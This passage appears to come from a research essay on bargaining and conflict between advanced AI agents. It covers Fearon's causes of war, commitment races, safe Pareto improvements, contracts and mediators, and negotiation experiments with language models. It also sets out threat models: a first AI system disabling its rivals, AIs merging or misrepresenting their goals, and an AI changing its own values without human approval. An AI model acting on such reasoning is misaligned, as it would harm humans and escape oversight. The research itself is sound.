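Agents may overlook the bargaining range because they disagree about who would win. If A and B each think they have a 70% chance of winning, each values fighting at 0.6, and no split of the prize gives both that much.

Fearon, following the economist John Harsanyi, argues that rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate. If they disagree, at least one must know something the other does not, such as the quality of its weapons or how much loss it is willing to bear. They could avoid a fight by sharing what they know, but each has a reason to bluff.

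Suppose A and B are equally likely to win a fight over a prize worth 1. Fighting would cost A 0.1, but A doesn't know whether it would cost B 0.1 or 0.4. A makes a single offer, and they fight if B rejects it. A tough B, with the lower cost, needs at least 0.4, while a soft B will accept 0.1. A can avoid a fight by offering 0.4 and keeping 0.6. If A offers only 0.1, it keeps 0.9 when B is soft but has to fight when B is tough, which is worth 0.4 to A. If A thinks both types are equally likely, the low offer is worth (0.9 + 0.4)/2 = 0.65 on average, so A makes the low offer and fights half the time. A would offer 0.4 only if it thought the chance of a soft B was below 40%.

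A tough B can't prevent this by announcing that it is tough, because a soft B would make the same announcement to get 0.4 instead of 0.1. To be believed, B has to do something a soft B would not dare to do, such as mobilising its forces. Fearon concludes that sometimes the only convincing signals are actions that create a real risk of war.

An agent may also hide its strength because revealing that strength would reduce it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5, many Russians dismissed the Japanese military, perhaps because Japan kept its capabilities secret. The British, Japan's allies, judged it more accurately. Japan could have corrected the Russian view by explaining how it planned to win, but that would have helped Russia prepare.

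Reputation is another motive. A small state may fight a war it expects to lose to deter others from attacking it. Fearon mentions Finland's resistance to the Soviet Union as a possible example. An AI agent whose copies deal with thousands of partners could have a similar reason to refuse a reasonable settlement in any one dispute.

AI agents may be better than states at proving what they know. In the example, if a tough B could prove how little it would lose by fighting, it would do so, and A would infer that a B without proof was soft. A would then offer 0.4 to a tough B and 0.1 to a soft one, and they would never fight. Clifton notes that this reasoning can fail when the proof exposes a weakness or a secret technology. He suggests that agents could make copies of themselves, which would inspect each other and report back only what is needed for a deal.

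Even so, a very complex system's willingness to fight may be impossible to summarise, so other agents could learn it only by running simulations that need a lot of computing power. Building a more transparent successor also takes time, and an agent that stops to do this could fall behind a rival. Clifton thinks the danger of fighting is greatest early on, when AI systems may be able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect each other or redesign themselves.

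### Shifting power

Agents can also fight when neither has private information. Suppose A and B will divide a prize worth 1 now and another prize later. The later prize is worth F, where F is how much B values the future relative to the present. A's chance of winning a fight is 0.5 now but will rise to 0.9 before they divide the later prize. A fight reduces each agent's payoff by 0.1, and the winner takes everything from then on.

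1. If B fights now, it has an even chance of winning both prizes, so fighting is worth 0.5(1 + F) − 0.1.
2. If B keeps the peace, the most A can give it now is the whole current prize, worth 1. Once A is stronger, it will leave B only what B could get by fighting at that point, which is 0.1F − 0.1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.1F − 0.1.
3. B prefers to fight now if 0.5(1 + F) − 0.1 > 1 + 0.1F − 0.1. This simplifies to 0.4F > 0.5, or F > 1.25.

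If F is 3, each agent gets 1.9 on average from fighting now. Both would prefer to divide each prize equally, which would give each of them 2. But once A is stronger, it could get 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 = 2.6 by fighting for the later prize, compared with 1.5 under the agreement. B knows that A would break its promise and that peace would therefore give B at most 1.2, so B attacks before A becomes stronger.

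Patience helps cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but here, as in Wiseman's price wars, it makes peace harder, because the winner keeps what it gains permanently. Fearon's own version has a new prize to divide in every round, without end. If A's chance of winning rises from *p*₁ to *p*₂ after the first round, B attacks when

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *b*(1 − δ)²,

where *b* is again B's cost of fighting. With the numbers above, B attacks if δ is more than about 0.58. As δ approaches 1, the right-hand side approaches zero, so even a small expected rise in A's chances is enough to cause war.

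Fearon stresses that B attacks because it fears the terms it would have to accept in peacetime, not because it fears an attack later. He quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

The rising agent can sometimes prevent a war by limiting its own growth. Suppose A gives up enough of its new resources that its chance of winning rises only to 0.6. B would then fight only if F was above 5. With F at 3, A could give B 0.8 of the current prize, and B would expect another 1.1 later, for a total of 1.9, the same as it could get by fighting. A would keep 2.1, more than the 1.9 it expects from war. An AI system could limit its growth by handing over computing capacity, but its rival would have to be able to check that it was not growing stronger in some other way.

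### First strikes and indivisible prizes

An advantage in striking first creates a similar problem. Suppose the odds are even if both agents attack at once, but an agent that attacks first wins 65% of the time. If each loses 0.1 by fighting, attacking first is worth 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55 to either agent. No split gives both that much, so any deal leaves at least one with a reason to break it. Both would still prefer a deal to a fight, since only one can strike first. With losses of this size, peace is stable only if the first attacker wins no more than 60% of the time.

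Fearon compares states that would gain by striking first to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a shoot-out, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. He doubts that this advantage often causes war by itself. European leaders in 1914 thought that striking first was a great advantage, yet they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks it more likely that first-strike advantages narrow the range of deals both sides would accept, which makes other problems harder to solve.

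Some prizes, such as a throne or a holy site, seem impossible to divide. Agents could still compromise by drawing lots, taking turns or paying compensation. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts without a war. But the loser of a lottery may refuse to accept the result. Suppose A would win a fight nine times in ten, and the two agents agree to roll a ten-sided die that gives A the prize on nine sides. If A loses the roll, it can still fight and win nine times in ten, so B would end up with the prize only 1% of the time. For this reason, Powell (2006) argued that indivisible prizes are another case in which agents can't commit to an agreement, rather than a separate cause of war.

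### Different standards of fairness

Even if two agents trust each other's promises and share all their information, they still have to choose one of the many deals in the bargaining range. Each might use a reasonable rule for choosing, but the two rules may lead to different deals.

Suppose A and B have 100 hours of computing time to divide. Each hour is worth 1 to whichever agent uses it. A can use all 100 hours, but B can use at most 50. If they fail to agree, both get nothing. Two standard rules give different answers:

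- The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two agents' gains. B's gain is the number of hours it gets, *h*, and A's is 100 − *h*. Their product, *h*(100 − *h*), is highest when *h* is 50, so each agent gets 50 hours.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could have gained. A could have gained 100 and B 50, so A gets about 67 hours and B about 33.

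B's limit doesn't affect the Nash solution, because ruling out options the agents wouldn't have chosen anyway makes no difference. The split would be the same if B could use all 100 hours. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, B gets less because the limit leaves it less to gain. If A insists on the 67 hours it would get under Kalai–Smorodinsky and B insists on the 50 it would get under Nash, their demands add up to 117 hours, more than the 100 available, and both get nothing.

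In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Stefan Torges argues that greater intelligence would not necessarily enable agents to agree on a deal that benefits both. He suggests that even a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev could not have been sure of settling the Cuban Missile Crisis. They could have tried to agree on a rule for dividing the gains, but each rule favours one side, so they would have had to bargain over the rule, then over how to choose it, and so on.

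An agent could avoid such fights by accepting any offer better than fighting, but others would then offer it as little as possible. Agents therefore have a reason to reject offers they consider unfair, even when accepting would leave them better off.

Torges sees a similar problem with beliefs, because agents interpret evidence in light of their prior beliefs and, he argues, no single set of priors is uniquely rational. In the bluffing example, A makes the risky offer if it thinks the chance of a soft B is above 40%. If A's initial belief differs from what B expects, B might take a low offer for a bluff, or A might take B's threat for one. In AI systems, such beliefs could depend on details of the training environment or even on the random numbers used to start training. This challenges Harsanyi's assumption that agents with the same information will agree, so sharing information might not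 be enough to prevent a fight.

The best evidence that separately trained agents develop different standards comes from studies of people. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Torges cites a study in which average offers were typically 42% to 48% among Western university students but ranged from 25% to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies. Most studies have also found that people cooperate less in games with people from other cultures than with people from their own. He considers this second finding weak evidence, because people may just trust strangers less.

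Torges thinks that AI developers are better placed to solve the problem than the systems they build. Developers can already see that a conflict would be terrible but know less about which rule would favour them, so they have less to argue about. Still, developers in a close race might each insist on the arrangement they expect to suit them best. Torges also acknowledges that many advanced systems might be reasonable enough to work out a fair rule together, though he sees no guarantee that training will produce such systems.

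### Races to commit

An agent might try to win a dispute by committing to its demand before the other does. Suppose that fighting now costs each agent 0.3, so that a fight is worth only 0.2 to each. If both stay flexible, they split the prize equally. Either can instead lock in a demand for 60%, which a flexible partner will accept:

| | B stays flexible | B locks in 60% |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.6 |
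| **A locks in 60%** | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.2 |

If B sees that A has already locked in its demand, B does best to accept 0.4. Each agent therefore wants to commit first. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) warns that agents that choose their actions purely by the expected consequences may commit as soon as they can, sometimes too soon and with disastrous results.

Agents can fight because each may have to commit before it knows what the other has done. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of what is at stake. Because verifying a commitment takes time, both might do this before either learns of the other's commitment.

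In the table, if A thinks B will lock in with probability *z*, locking in is worth 0.6 − 0.4*z* to A and staying flexible is worth 0.5 − 0.1*z*. A should lock in if *z* is below one third. If each agent thinks the other's chance of locking in is below one third, both lock in and they fight. Making the fight so destructive that both get nothing lowers the threshold to one fifth, but they may still both lock in and fight.

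DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), describes a way for such conflicts to arise even if every commitment is fully credible and the agents have no private information that could cause a fight. The model has two phases. In the first, each agent can do three things:

- commit to a bargaining program, or to limits on which program it will use;
- open or close channels through which it learns about the other's commitments;
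- prepare, for example by thinking or by developing better ways to make commitments.

The second phase begins once each agent knows which program the other has chosen. The agents then report their demands and what they will do if they cannot agree. If the demands are compatible, they split the resource accordingly. Otherwise, each carries out its stated alternative, which may be to walk away or to fight.

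The programs can make flexible demands. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, a program demands everything if it can prove that the other program would eventually give in, and otherwise insists on at least half. An agent can also make a partial commitment early, such as by creating a successor that must follow a particular decision theory, and settle the details later.

Agents with this flexibility may still fight. B could wait to see A's program and then choose compatible demands, but if A expects this, it can write a program that demands more from anyone who looks first. B could instead submit a program that lowers its demands whenever they clash with A's, but A's program could detect that rule and exploit it too. B may therefore decide not to look, to show A that trying to influence it is pointless. A might do the same, and they could then commit to incompatible demands.

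DiGiovanni does not assume the agents will reach a Nash equilibrium. In this model, the agents choose programs while still uncertain about each other, and each may have reasons to remain uncertain. The model is qualitative, so it does not show how often conflict would occur. It also leaves out reputation and the choices of human developers, both of which could encourage moderation. DiGiovanni is particularly interested in safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original demands.

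If A could credibly commit to sharing the later prize, that would solve the problem of shifting power. But Clifton warns that credible commitments could also make incompatible demands more likely.

### The case for cheap agreement

Others expect advanced AI systems to settle their differences easily. Wei Dai argues in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* that AI systems will probably coordinate much more easily than people do, and on a larger scale. For example, they could merge into a single agent whose goal combines theirs. If A and B merged before A grew stronger, A would no longer exist as a separate agent that could break its promise.

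Merging into a single agent would be a powerful solution to commitment problems, and agents that could do it would have an advantage over those that couldn't. But they would first have to agree on how much weight the new agent gives to each of their goals, which is another bargaining problem. They would also need to identify each other's goals, which may be hard if those goals are spread across a neural network's parameters or if an agent misrepresents its goals to get a better deal.

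If Dai is right, humans might not share in the benefits. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that people could live safely alongside far more capable machines if the machines kept peace among themselves with the same laws they used with people. Dai replies that machines that could merge would not need such laws. An AI system that lets humans shut it down might also be unable to merge with one that doesn't, which would put the safer system at a disadvantage.

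The forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* made a more specific case for optimism about artificial superintelligence (ASI). It argued that an agent could resist pressure from another's commitments simply by not simulating the other agent until it had made its own commitments. In April 2025 the author added that this argument had a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the proposed solution might stop a small overlap between two agents' demands from escalating into disaster.

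Experiments with language models give some support to both sides. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026) reports on more than 5,000 negotiation games involving over 30 models. More capable models captured more of the joint gains, but also took more from weaker partners. Giving models more computation for reasoning did not reliably improve their results. Greater ability thus seems to help agents avoid waste, at least in games where they cannot destroy each other or make irrevocable commitments.

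Clifton accepts that highly capable agents might overcome private information and the inability to make promises, but argues that they could still make incompatible commitments while uncertain about each other. An agreement to resolve clashes through a second round of bargaining would help, but only if the agents made it before they committed.

### The number and relative strength of AI systems

Dai's argument assumes that AI systems will have time to negotiate. The first powerful system might instead disable its rivals before they can defend themselves. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, model when this would succeed. The first system's attack succeeds if

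attack time < lag time + defence time,

where the lag is how far the second system's development is behind the first's. Suppose that the first system needs 30 days to prepare an attack, while the second starts 15 days later and needs 3 days to build a defence. The defence is ready on day 18, so both systems survive. If the attack takes 6 days and the lag is 60, the second system has no chance. How long each system takes to become powerful doesn't matter in this model, as long as both take equally long.

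Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the leading agent to attack unless failure would leave it worse off, for example because the survivors would stop trading with it. More rivals make an attack less attractive, because the leader has to defeat all of them to gain full control and may also need to defend itself against each of them. Doubt about who is ahead also makes an attack less attractive, because an agent that might be behind is less confident that its attack will succeed and more worried about being attacked first.

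This seems to contradict Fearon, who treats uncertainty about strength as a cause of war. The conclusions differ because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the agents don't bargain. Uncertainty can deter an attack when no deal is possible, but it can also keep agents who could make a deal from finding one. Keeping AI systems ignorant of each other's strength could therefore make conflict either less or more likely.

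They defend their assumption with Fearon's own arguments. The systems would have private information and reasons to misrepresent it. The weaker one would gain little by making concessions, since the leader could take them and attack anyway. If the leader's advantage grows over time, each concession may only make a later attack more tempting. They acknowledge that this could change if the two systems had a lot to gain from trade, or if the leader could credibly commit not to attack.

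Having several agents could make attacks riskier, but it could also make bargaining harder. With two agents, any split in the bargaining range leaves both better off than fighting. With three, two can join forces against the third, and in the three-agent example described earlier, every possible division was vulnerable to such an alliance.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that humanity would be safer with several superintelligent systems than with one. If each system had a 10% chance of sharing human values, a single system would probably not share them, but a large population would include some that did. This argument assumes the systems would not fight persistently, since their wars could kill or injure people. They are also unsure about pushing for more such systems, because more projects would make it harder for humanity to refrain from building dangerous systems or to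 disable existing ones.

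## Which contracts, mediators and commitments make an agreement hold?

Two agents may each gain by breaking a deal that both prefer to fighting. Promises alone can't prevent this, but the agents can change the game they are playing. A contract changes the payoffs, a mediator gives the agents a new move, and a merger leaves only one player.

### Contracts that move payoffs

In a contract, agents commit to pay each other amounts that depend on what they do. Suppose A and B play the usual Prisoner's Dilemma and agree that an agent that defects on a cooperator must pay it 3. The payoffs become:

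| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **A defects** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

A now gets 3 by cooperating, whatever B does, and at most 2 by defecting. Any payment above 2 makes cooperating better than defecting. A payment of 1.5 would compensate the victim but leave the defector with 3.5, which is more than the 3 from mutual cooperation.

Both agents must accept the contract before it takes effect. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by the economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that payments each agent promises on its own do not lead to cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the usual payoffs, A could promise B slightly more than 1 for cooperating while A defects, and a ruinous sum if A itself cooperates. A is then certain to defect, and B gets more by cooperating and taking the payment than the 1 it would get by defecting.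 A keeps almost 4, more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. B could do the same to A, so separate promises can't keep both agents cooperating for 3 each.

Contracts also need something that both agents value. If A gives B an object that matters only to A, B gains little.

### Mediators

A mediator is a third party to which agents can hand over their move. It announces its plan in advance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it could cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and defect on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. These are A's payoffs:

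| | B delegates | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| **A cooperates** | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **A defects** | 1 | 5 | 1 |

A never does worse by delegating than by choosing for itself, and it does better if B delegates too. The mediator needs no money or power to punish, and the agents don't have to read each other's code. But they must trust the mediator to follow its plan, and they must be unable to take back their move after delegating.

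### Disclosing a secret on conditions

Some deals fail because one side would have to reveal too much to prove its claims. In an example from *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), a country has a hidden weak point that inspectors assessing its army would also discover.

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, and each would lose 0.1 by going to war. B would win 70% of the time if it is strong and 30% if it is weak, and A thinks the two are equally likely. A does best to offer 0.2, which only a weak B accepts, so they fight half the time. A strong B could prove its strength by letting inspectors in, and A would then raise its offer to 0.6. But the inspections would also reveal a weak point, which A would attack. If B loses 0.2 from the attack, it ends up with 0.4, less than the 0.6 it expects from war, so it keeps the inspectors out.

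DiGiovanni and Clifton propose a device that discloses the secret only to a partner whose own device commits it to certain behaviour. B could let A inspect it only if A commits not to exploit the weak point and to give a strong B 0.65. A strong B then gets more than it would from war, and A keeps 0.35 instead of the 0.2 it expects from fighting a strong opponent. A weak B still gets 0.2.

With such devices, the agents can sustain any feasible outcome in which each gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it. This is another folk theorem, and it assumes nobody can fake a disclosure. If B could prove its strength without exposing the weak point, it would not need the device. But an AI agent might have to share its source code or all its neural network's parameters to prove one fact about itself, which could reveal many weak points.

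### Merging

If two agents merge into one that serves both their goals, neither is left to break the deal, but the new agent's design could still favour one side.

Suppose A and B pool 100 hours of computing time, and the new agent maximises a weighted sum of their goals, weighting A's at 0.51 and B's at 0.49. If every hour is worth the same to either goal, the new agent does best to spend all 100 hours on A's. If the value of the hours spent on a goal is instead the square root of their number, each extra hour is worth less, and the agent spends about 52 hours on A's goal and 48 on B's. Without diminishing returns, the agents would have to fix the shares directly or draw lots.

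The prospect of a merger can also start an arms race. Suppose two evenly matched agents want a prize worth 1, and a merger will give each a share equal to its chance of winning a war. Either can spend 0.05 on weapons that raise its chance by 0.1. If only A arms, it nets 0.55 and B gets 0.4. If both arm, each nets 0.45, instead of the 0.5 each would get if neither armed. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the merger doesn't solve it because the agents arm before they merge.

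### Safe Pareto improvements

Agents can sometimes make conflict less harmful without first agreeing on who should get what. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two countries that both want a desert containing oil. Each leaves the decision to a representative, who can demand or yield the desert, with or without an army. If only one country is armed, it gets 5 and the other gets −5, so both representatives will choose to arm.

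The countries can instead tell their representatives to stay unarmed, but to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war:

| Representatives' choices | Payoffs if armed | Payoffs the representatives pursue if unarmed | What the countries really get if unarmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| A demands, B yields | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| A yields, B demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
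| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. If they would have gone to war, each country is now better off by 4; otherwise its payoff is unchanged. In the equilibrium where each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time, they clash in one game out of 16 on average, so each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1.

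The change is a safe Pareto improvement because neither country is worse off, no matter how the representatives would have played. An ordinary settlement may be impossible because, if each country expects the other to yield, each expects to get 2, and no outcome gives both that much.

The method assumes that the representatives never choose an option that is worse whatever the other does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Each country's instruction must also apply only if the other country gives the matching one. Otherwise, a country could arm against an unarmed opponent and get 5.

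AI agents could agree to simulate a war and honour the result instead of fighting a real one. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda mentions single combat as a possible historical precedent. Agents could also add a renegotiation clause to their existing strategies. In one example, agent A insists on half of the influence over a successor's values, while agent B demands 80% and threatens to set off a doomsday device. With the clause, they make the same demands, but when these clash, both propose to fight for control without the device, so they still fight but destroy less.

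Payments between the agents make safe improvements possible in more games. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. If both dare, they crash and each gets −9. If only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3. One driver can also concede, but would never do so without an agreement, because conceding gives that driver 0 and the other 8. By agreeing to use this option in some cases and to share the 8, the drivers can move every payoff halfway to 5. Each then gets −2 in a crash, and a driver who swerves alone gets 3.

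### When an agent would refuse

An agent might still turn down a safe improvement, because its partner may bargain differently once clashes do less harm. In the desert example, suppose B's government knows that a clash will really be worth 1 to it and secretly tells its representative to demand every time. If A expected B to yield, it expected to get 2, but now it gets at most 1. A would therefore want proof that the improvement has not changed B's demands.

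Even that proof doesn't cover a partner that stays out of the arrangement. Such a partner might demand more because it knows A is willing to soften conflicts. The agents may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. If the countries could choose between a harmless clash that leaves the desert divided and one that gives it to A, they would have to bargain again. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that an agent could accept any improvement its partner proposes, provided no further safe improvement on it is possible. In many cases the agent would still gain something.

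*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) gives conditions under which each agent would want to join a renegotiation scheme that leaves no agent worse off than if it had given in completely. Each agent must be able to check what the other would have done in different circumstances, and must not expect agents who stay out to bargain harder against it.

Once an agent has locked in a rigid demand, it may be unable to add a renegotiation clause. Some safe improvements also require an agent to change what it values, and a developer might, for good safety reasons, forbid such changes without human approval. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that this rule could block a safe improvement in an emergency when the AI system can't reach anyone to approve it.

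### Which mechanisms work for language models?

Tewolde and colleagues compared several mechanisms on the same six models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and the weaker GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. The models played a Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player game about contributing to a common fund, a trust game in which one player invests and the other can keep the returns, and the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each gain by naming a slightly lower price than the other. The researchers instructed each model to maximise its own points.

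With repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. With reputation, partners changed every round, and players saw their new partner's recent record. In one version, they also saw the records of that partner's past partners. For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a design, and the players voted on the proposals and then decided whether to use the winning design.

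This table gives the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved, where 0% is the payoff if everyone defects and 100% the payoff if everyone cooperates:

| Mechanism | Average of all match-ups | After simulated evolution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 23% | – |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | – |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
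| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

In theory, repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can all sustain full cooperation, so the large differences in results come from how the models used them. Models nearly always accepted the winning contract, but GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to a mediator. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as the best option but then chose at random in order to "stay unpredictable".

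Reputation worked badly because the models did not reward good records. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no record. They also cooperated more when another round was less likely, although under the theory of repeated games they should have cooperated less.

Contracts produced the largest total gain, but the models did not share it equally. Gemini without reasoning averaged 114% of the gain from full cooperation, while Claude averaged only 56%, partly because it could be too generous.

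In the simulated evolution, models with above-average payoffs became more common over 1,000 steps. This removed the more cooperative models when there was no mechanism, but with repetition, mediation or contracts it removed models that used the mechanism badly, and cooperation became almost complete. Competition can therefore favour cooperation if the rules reward cooperating. However, the simulation only changed how common each existing model was. Training models to exploit the mechanisms would be a harder test.

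### Contracts that models negotiate themselves

Real agreements are often more complicated than a payment for defecting. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested six language models on a board game in which two players each try to reach the far corner. Players must give up a chip of the matching colour to enter a red or blue tile. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue. Players who reach the goal score 20 points plus 5 for each chip they have left.

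Players could promise to pay for some of each other's moves. Without a contract, they broke 32% of these promises on average. The share broken ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the game. Some contracts were about sharing the points for finishing, and others were about paying for tiles. The tile contracts came in two forms. In the program version, a separate judge model turned their agreement into a list of tiles and who would pay for each. Both players had to approve the list, and the game then made the payments automatically. In the other version, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and the judge reread the negotiation on every turn to decide whether it covered the move. On boards where each player needed two of the other's chips, these were the results with and without a tile contract:

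| Agreement | Both players reached the goal |
|---|---|
| Contract enforced by program | 79% |
| No contract | 61% |
| Contract read by a judge | 46% |

The judge's rulings do not seem to explain the poor result, since Wyse and colleagues found them highly accurate. Both forms of contract also covered about the same number of tiles, roughly 2.6 of the 4 that players needed per game. But players with a program contract went on to propose 3.0 further deals per game and accept 1.4, while players with an ordinary-language contract proposed 1.4 and accepted 0.7. Players with an ordinary-language contract also cited it more often as a reason not to trade, even though it did not cover all the tiles they needed.

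So the experiment shows that a vague agreement can make agents overconfident, but it doesn't show that judges enforce agreements worse than programs do. It used only 20 boards of this kind, mostly with one game per model on each board, and every model played against a copy of itself. Wyse and colleagues also note that precise contracts may do worse when the parties can't foresee every outcome, which is where a judge would be most useful.

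The subject of the contract also affected who gained. On boards where one player could finish alone, program contracts about tiles raised the weaker player's score by 68% and did not significantly change the stronger player's. Contracts about sharing points often had very unequal terms. Stronger players who made take-it-or-leave-it offers negotiated an average net gain of 7.4 points.

### Three agents and the core

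With three or more agents, some may gain by making a contract that leaves out the rest. Suppose A, B and C can share a prize of 12, and any two of them can take all of it. If they split it equally, each gets 4, but A and B could agree to take 6 each. C could then offer B 7 and keep 5. A, left with nothing, could offer C 6, and so on.

No split ends this bidding, just as none did in the earlier example, where any two of three agents could earn 9 without the third. To stop bidding, the three pairs would now need a total of 36, but their shares still add up to only 24.

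The core is the set of splits from which no group can break away and make all its members better off. In this game the core is empty. If three agents together can get *V*, any two can get *v* and one alone gets nothing, a split is in the core only if each pair's share is at least *v*. The three pairs' shares add up to 2*V*, because each agent is in two pairs, so 2*V* must be at least 3*v*. The core therefore contains a split only if *v* is at most two thirds of *V*. If any pair could take only 7 of the 12, the core would contain the equal split and any other split that gave no agent more than 5.

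A split in the core can be very unfair. Suppose A owns the only data centre, so A can take the prize with either B or C, but B and C can't take it without A. The only split in the core then gives A all 12, because if B got anything, A and C could leave B out and divide B's share between them.

Perfect enforcement does not solve the problem of an empty core. Once A and B sign a binding contract, B can't leave for a better offer from C. But nothing determines which two agents sign first, and the one left out gets nothing, so each has a reason to rush. A contract among all three that banned separate deals would hold once signed. Until then, some pair could always do better without the third, and the contest would restart when the contract expired.

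Neither experiment tested this. Wyse and colleagues studied only pairs, and the three-player game in CoopEval had a single contract for the whole group.

### Who enforces the contract?

In both experiments, the game software carried out the agreements, and the players could not interfere with it. But a powerful agent might be able to resist, bribe or threaten a court.

If the contract makes a defector pay 3 and the enforcer collects the payment with probability *e*, defecting on a cooperator is worth 5 − 3*e*, so the contract deters cheating only if *e* is at least two thirds. A payment of 10 would work with an *e* of only 0.2, but the enforcer would have to be able to take 10 from the cheat. An agent strong enough to make *e* close to zero faces the ordinary dilemma again.

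Each agent could pay a deposit in advance, so that if it breaks the agreement, the enforcer only has to keep the deposit rather than seize anything. A program on a shared ledger could hold the money and pay it out automatically. But the program couldn't force an agent to hand over a data centre, and a deposit is no use if the agent can steal it back.

Several agents of similar strength could enforce contracts against any one of them. If one of ten equal agents cheats, it faces nine others. Those nine still need a reason to accept the losses from punishing it, and the cheater may offer some of them a share of its gains to stay out. A group with an empty core, where some subgroup could do better by abandoning any given agreement, would be especially open to such offers.

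Agents could also bind themselves, which requires an inspector but not a stronger power to enforce the agreement. DiGiovanni suggests that they might retrain a successor to have certain goals and verify the result with interpretability tools, which examine a neural network's inner workings. A weak but competent inspector could verify the successors of two much stronger agents if they gave it access. It would also have to know that neither agent was hiding another copy or would change its successor later.

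Finally, the agents could build an enforcer stronger than themselves. Suppose A and B each control 100 units of resources and transfer them to a jointly designed agent, one unit at a time. An agent that stops early keeps at most one unit more than its partner. Once each has transferred 34 units, the joint agent has 68 and is stronger than either A or B, which have 66 each. After 51 units each, it is stronger than both together and can enforce the remaining transfers. A and B must check the design before then, because afterwards they cannot correct it by force. The joint agent would enforce whatever they built into it, which might not include their contracts with weaker parties.

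## Do agents that learn from experience arrive at cooperation?

Agents that sign a contract or build a joint enforcer have to work out in advance what they would gain. Many AI systems instead acquire their behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which they try actions, observe the payoffs and adjust to increase them. The folk theorems show that cooperation can be an equilibrium for such agents, but not that they will learn to cooperate.

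### Why simple learners defect

In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, any chance of cooperating lowers an agent's expected payoff. An agent that learns by gradient ascent, which means repeatedly taking small steps in the direction that most increases its payoff, therefore cooperates less and less often until it always defects. If A and B both learn this way, both end up defecting.

Memory makes reciprocity possible, but simple learners rarely learn to reciprocate. Early in training, B's responses to A are more or less random, so A gains nothing by cooperating and learns to defect. B also learns to defect, before either has a reason to reciprocate. Each treats the other as a fixed part of its environment, although its own behaviour affects what the other learns.

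In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained 50 pairs of these "naive" learners, whose strategies could depend on the previous round. Each agent received −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. The pairs averaged −1.98, even though δ was 0.96, far above the minimum for cooperation.

Some independent learners do better. In *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Schaefer (2023) simulated pairs of Q-learners, which keep a running estimate of what each action is worth in each situation, usually pick the better one and occasionally try the other. With a memory of one round, the pairs reached cooperation for some payoffs and discount factors, but only under conditions more favourable than the grim-trigger threshold requires. Their cooperation rates closely tracked those of people in laboratory games, with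 correlations above 0.8. Algorithms of this kind can also learn to keep prices high in simulated markets.

### A population that learns at different speeds

Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, found that even purely self-interested gradient learners can reach cooperation if there are many of them and some learn faster than others. In their game, an agent that cooperates pays a cost *c* to give its partner a larger benefit *b*. A strategy consists of two probabilities:

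- reciprocity, *p*, is the chance of cooperating after the partner has cooperated;
- forgiveness, *q*, is the chance of cooperating after the partner has defected.

Constant defection has *p* and *q* both at 0, and tit for tat has *p* at 1 and *q* at 0. Wolfe and Plotkin keep both probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999, which amounts to a small error rate.

The difference *p* − *q* is an agent's degree of reciprocity, *r*. If A cooperates in a share *x* of rounds in the long run, B cooperates in a share *q* + *rx*, where *q* and *r* are B's. A's average payoff is then

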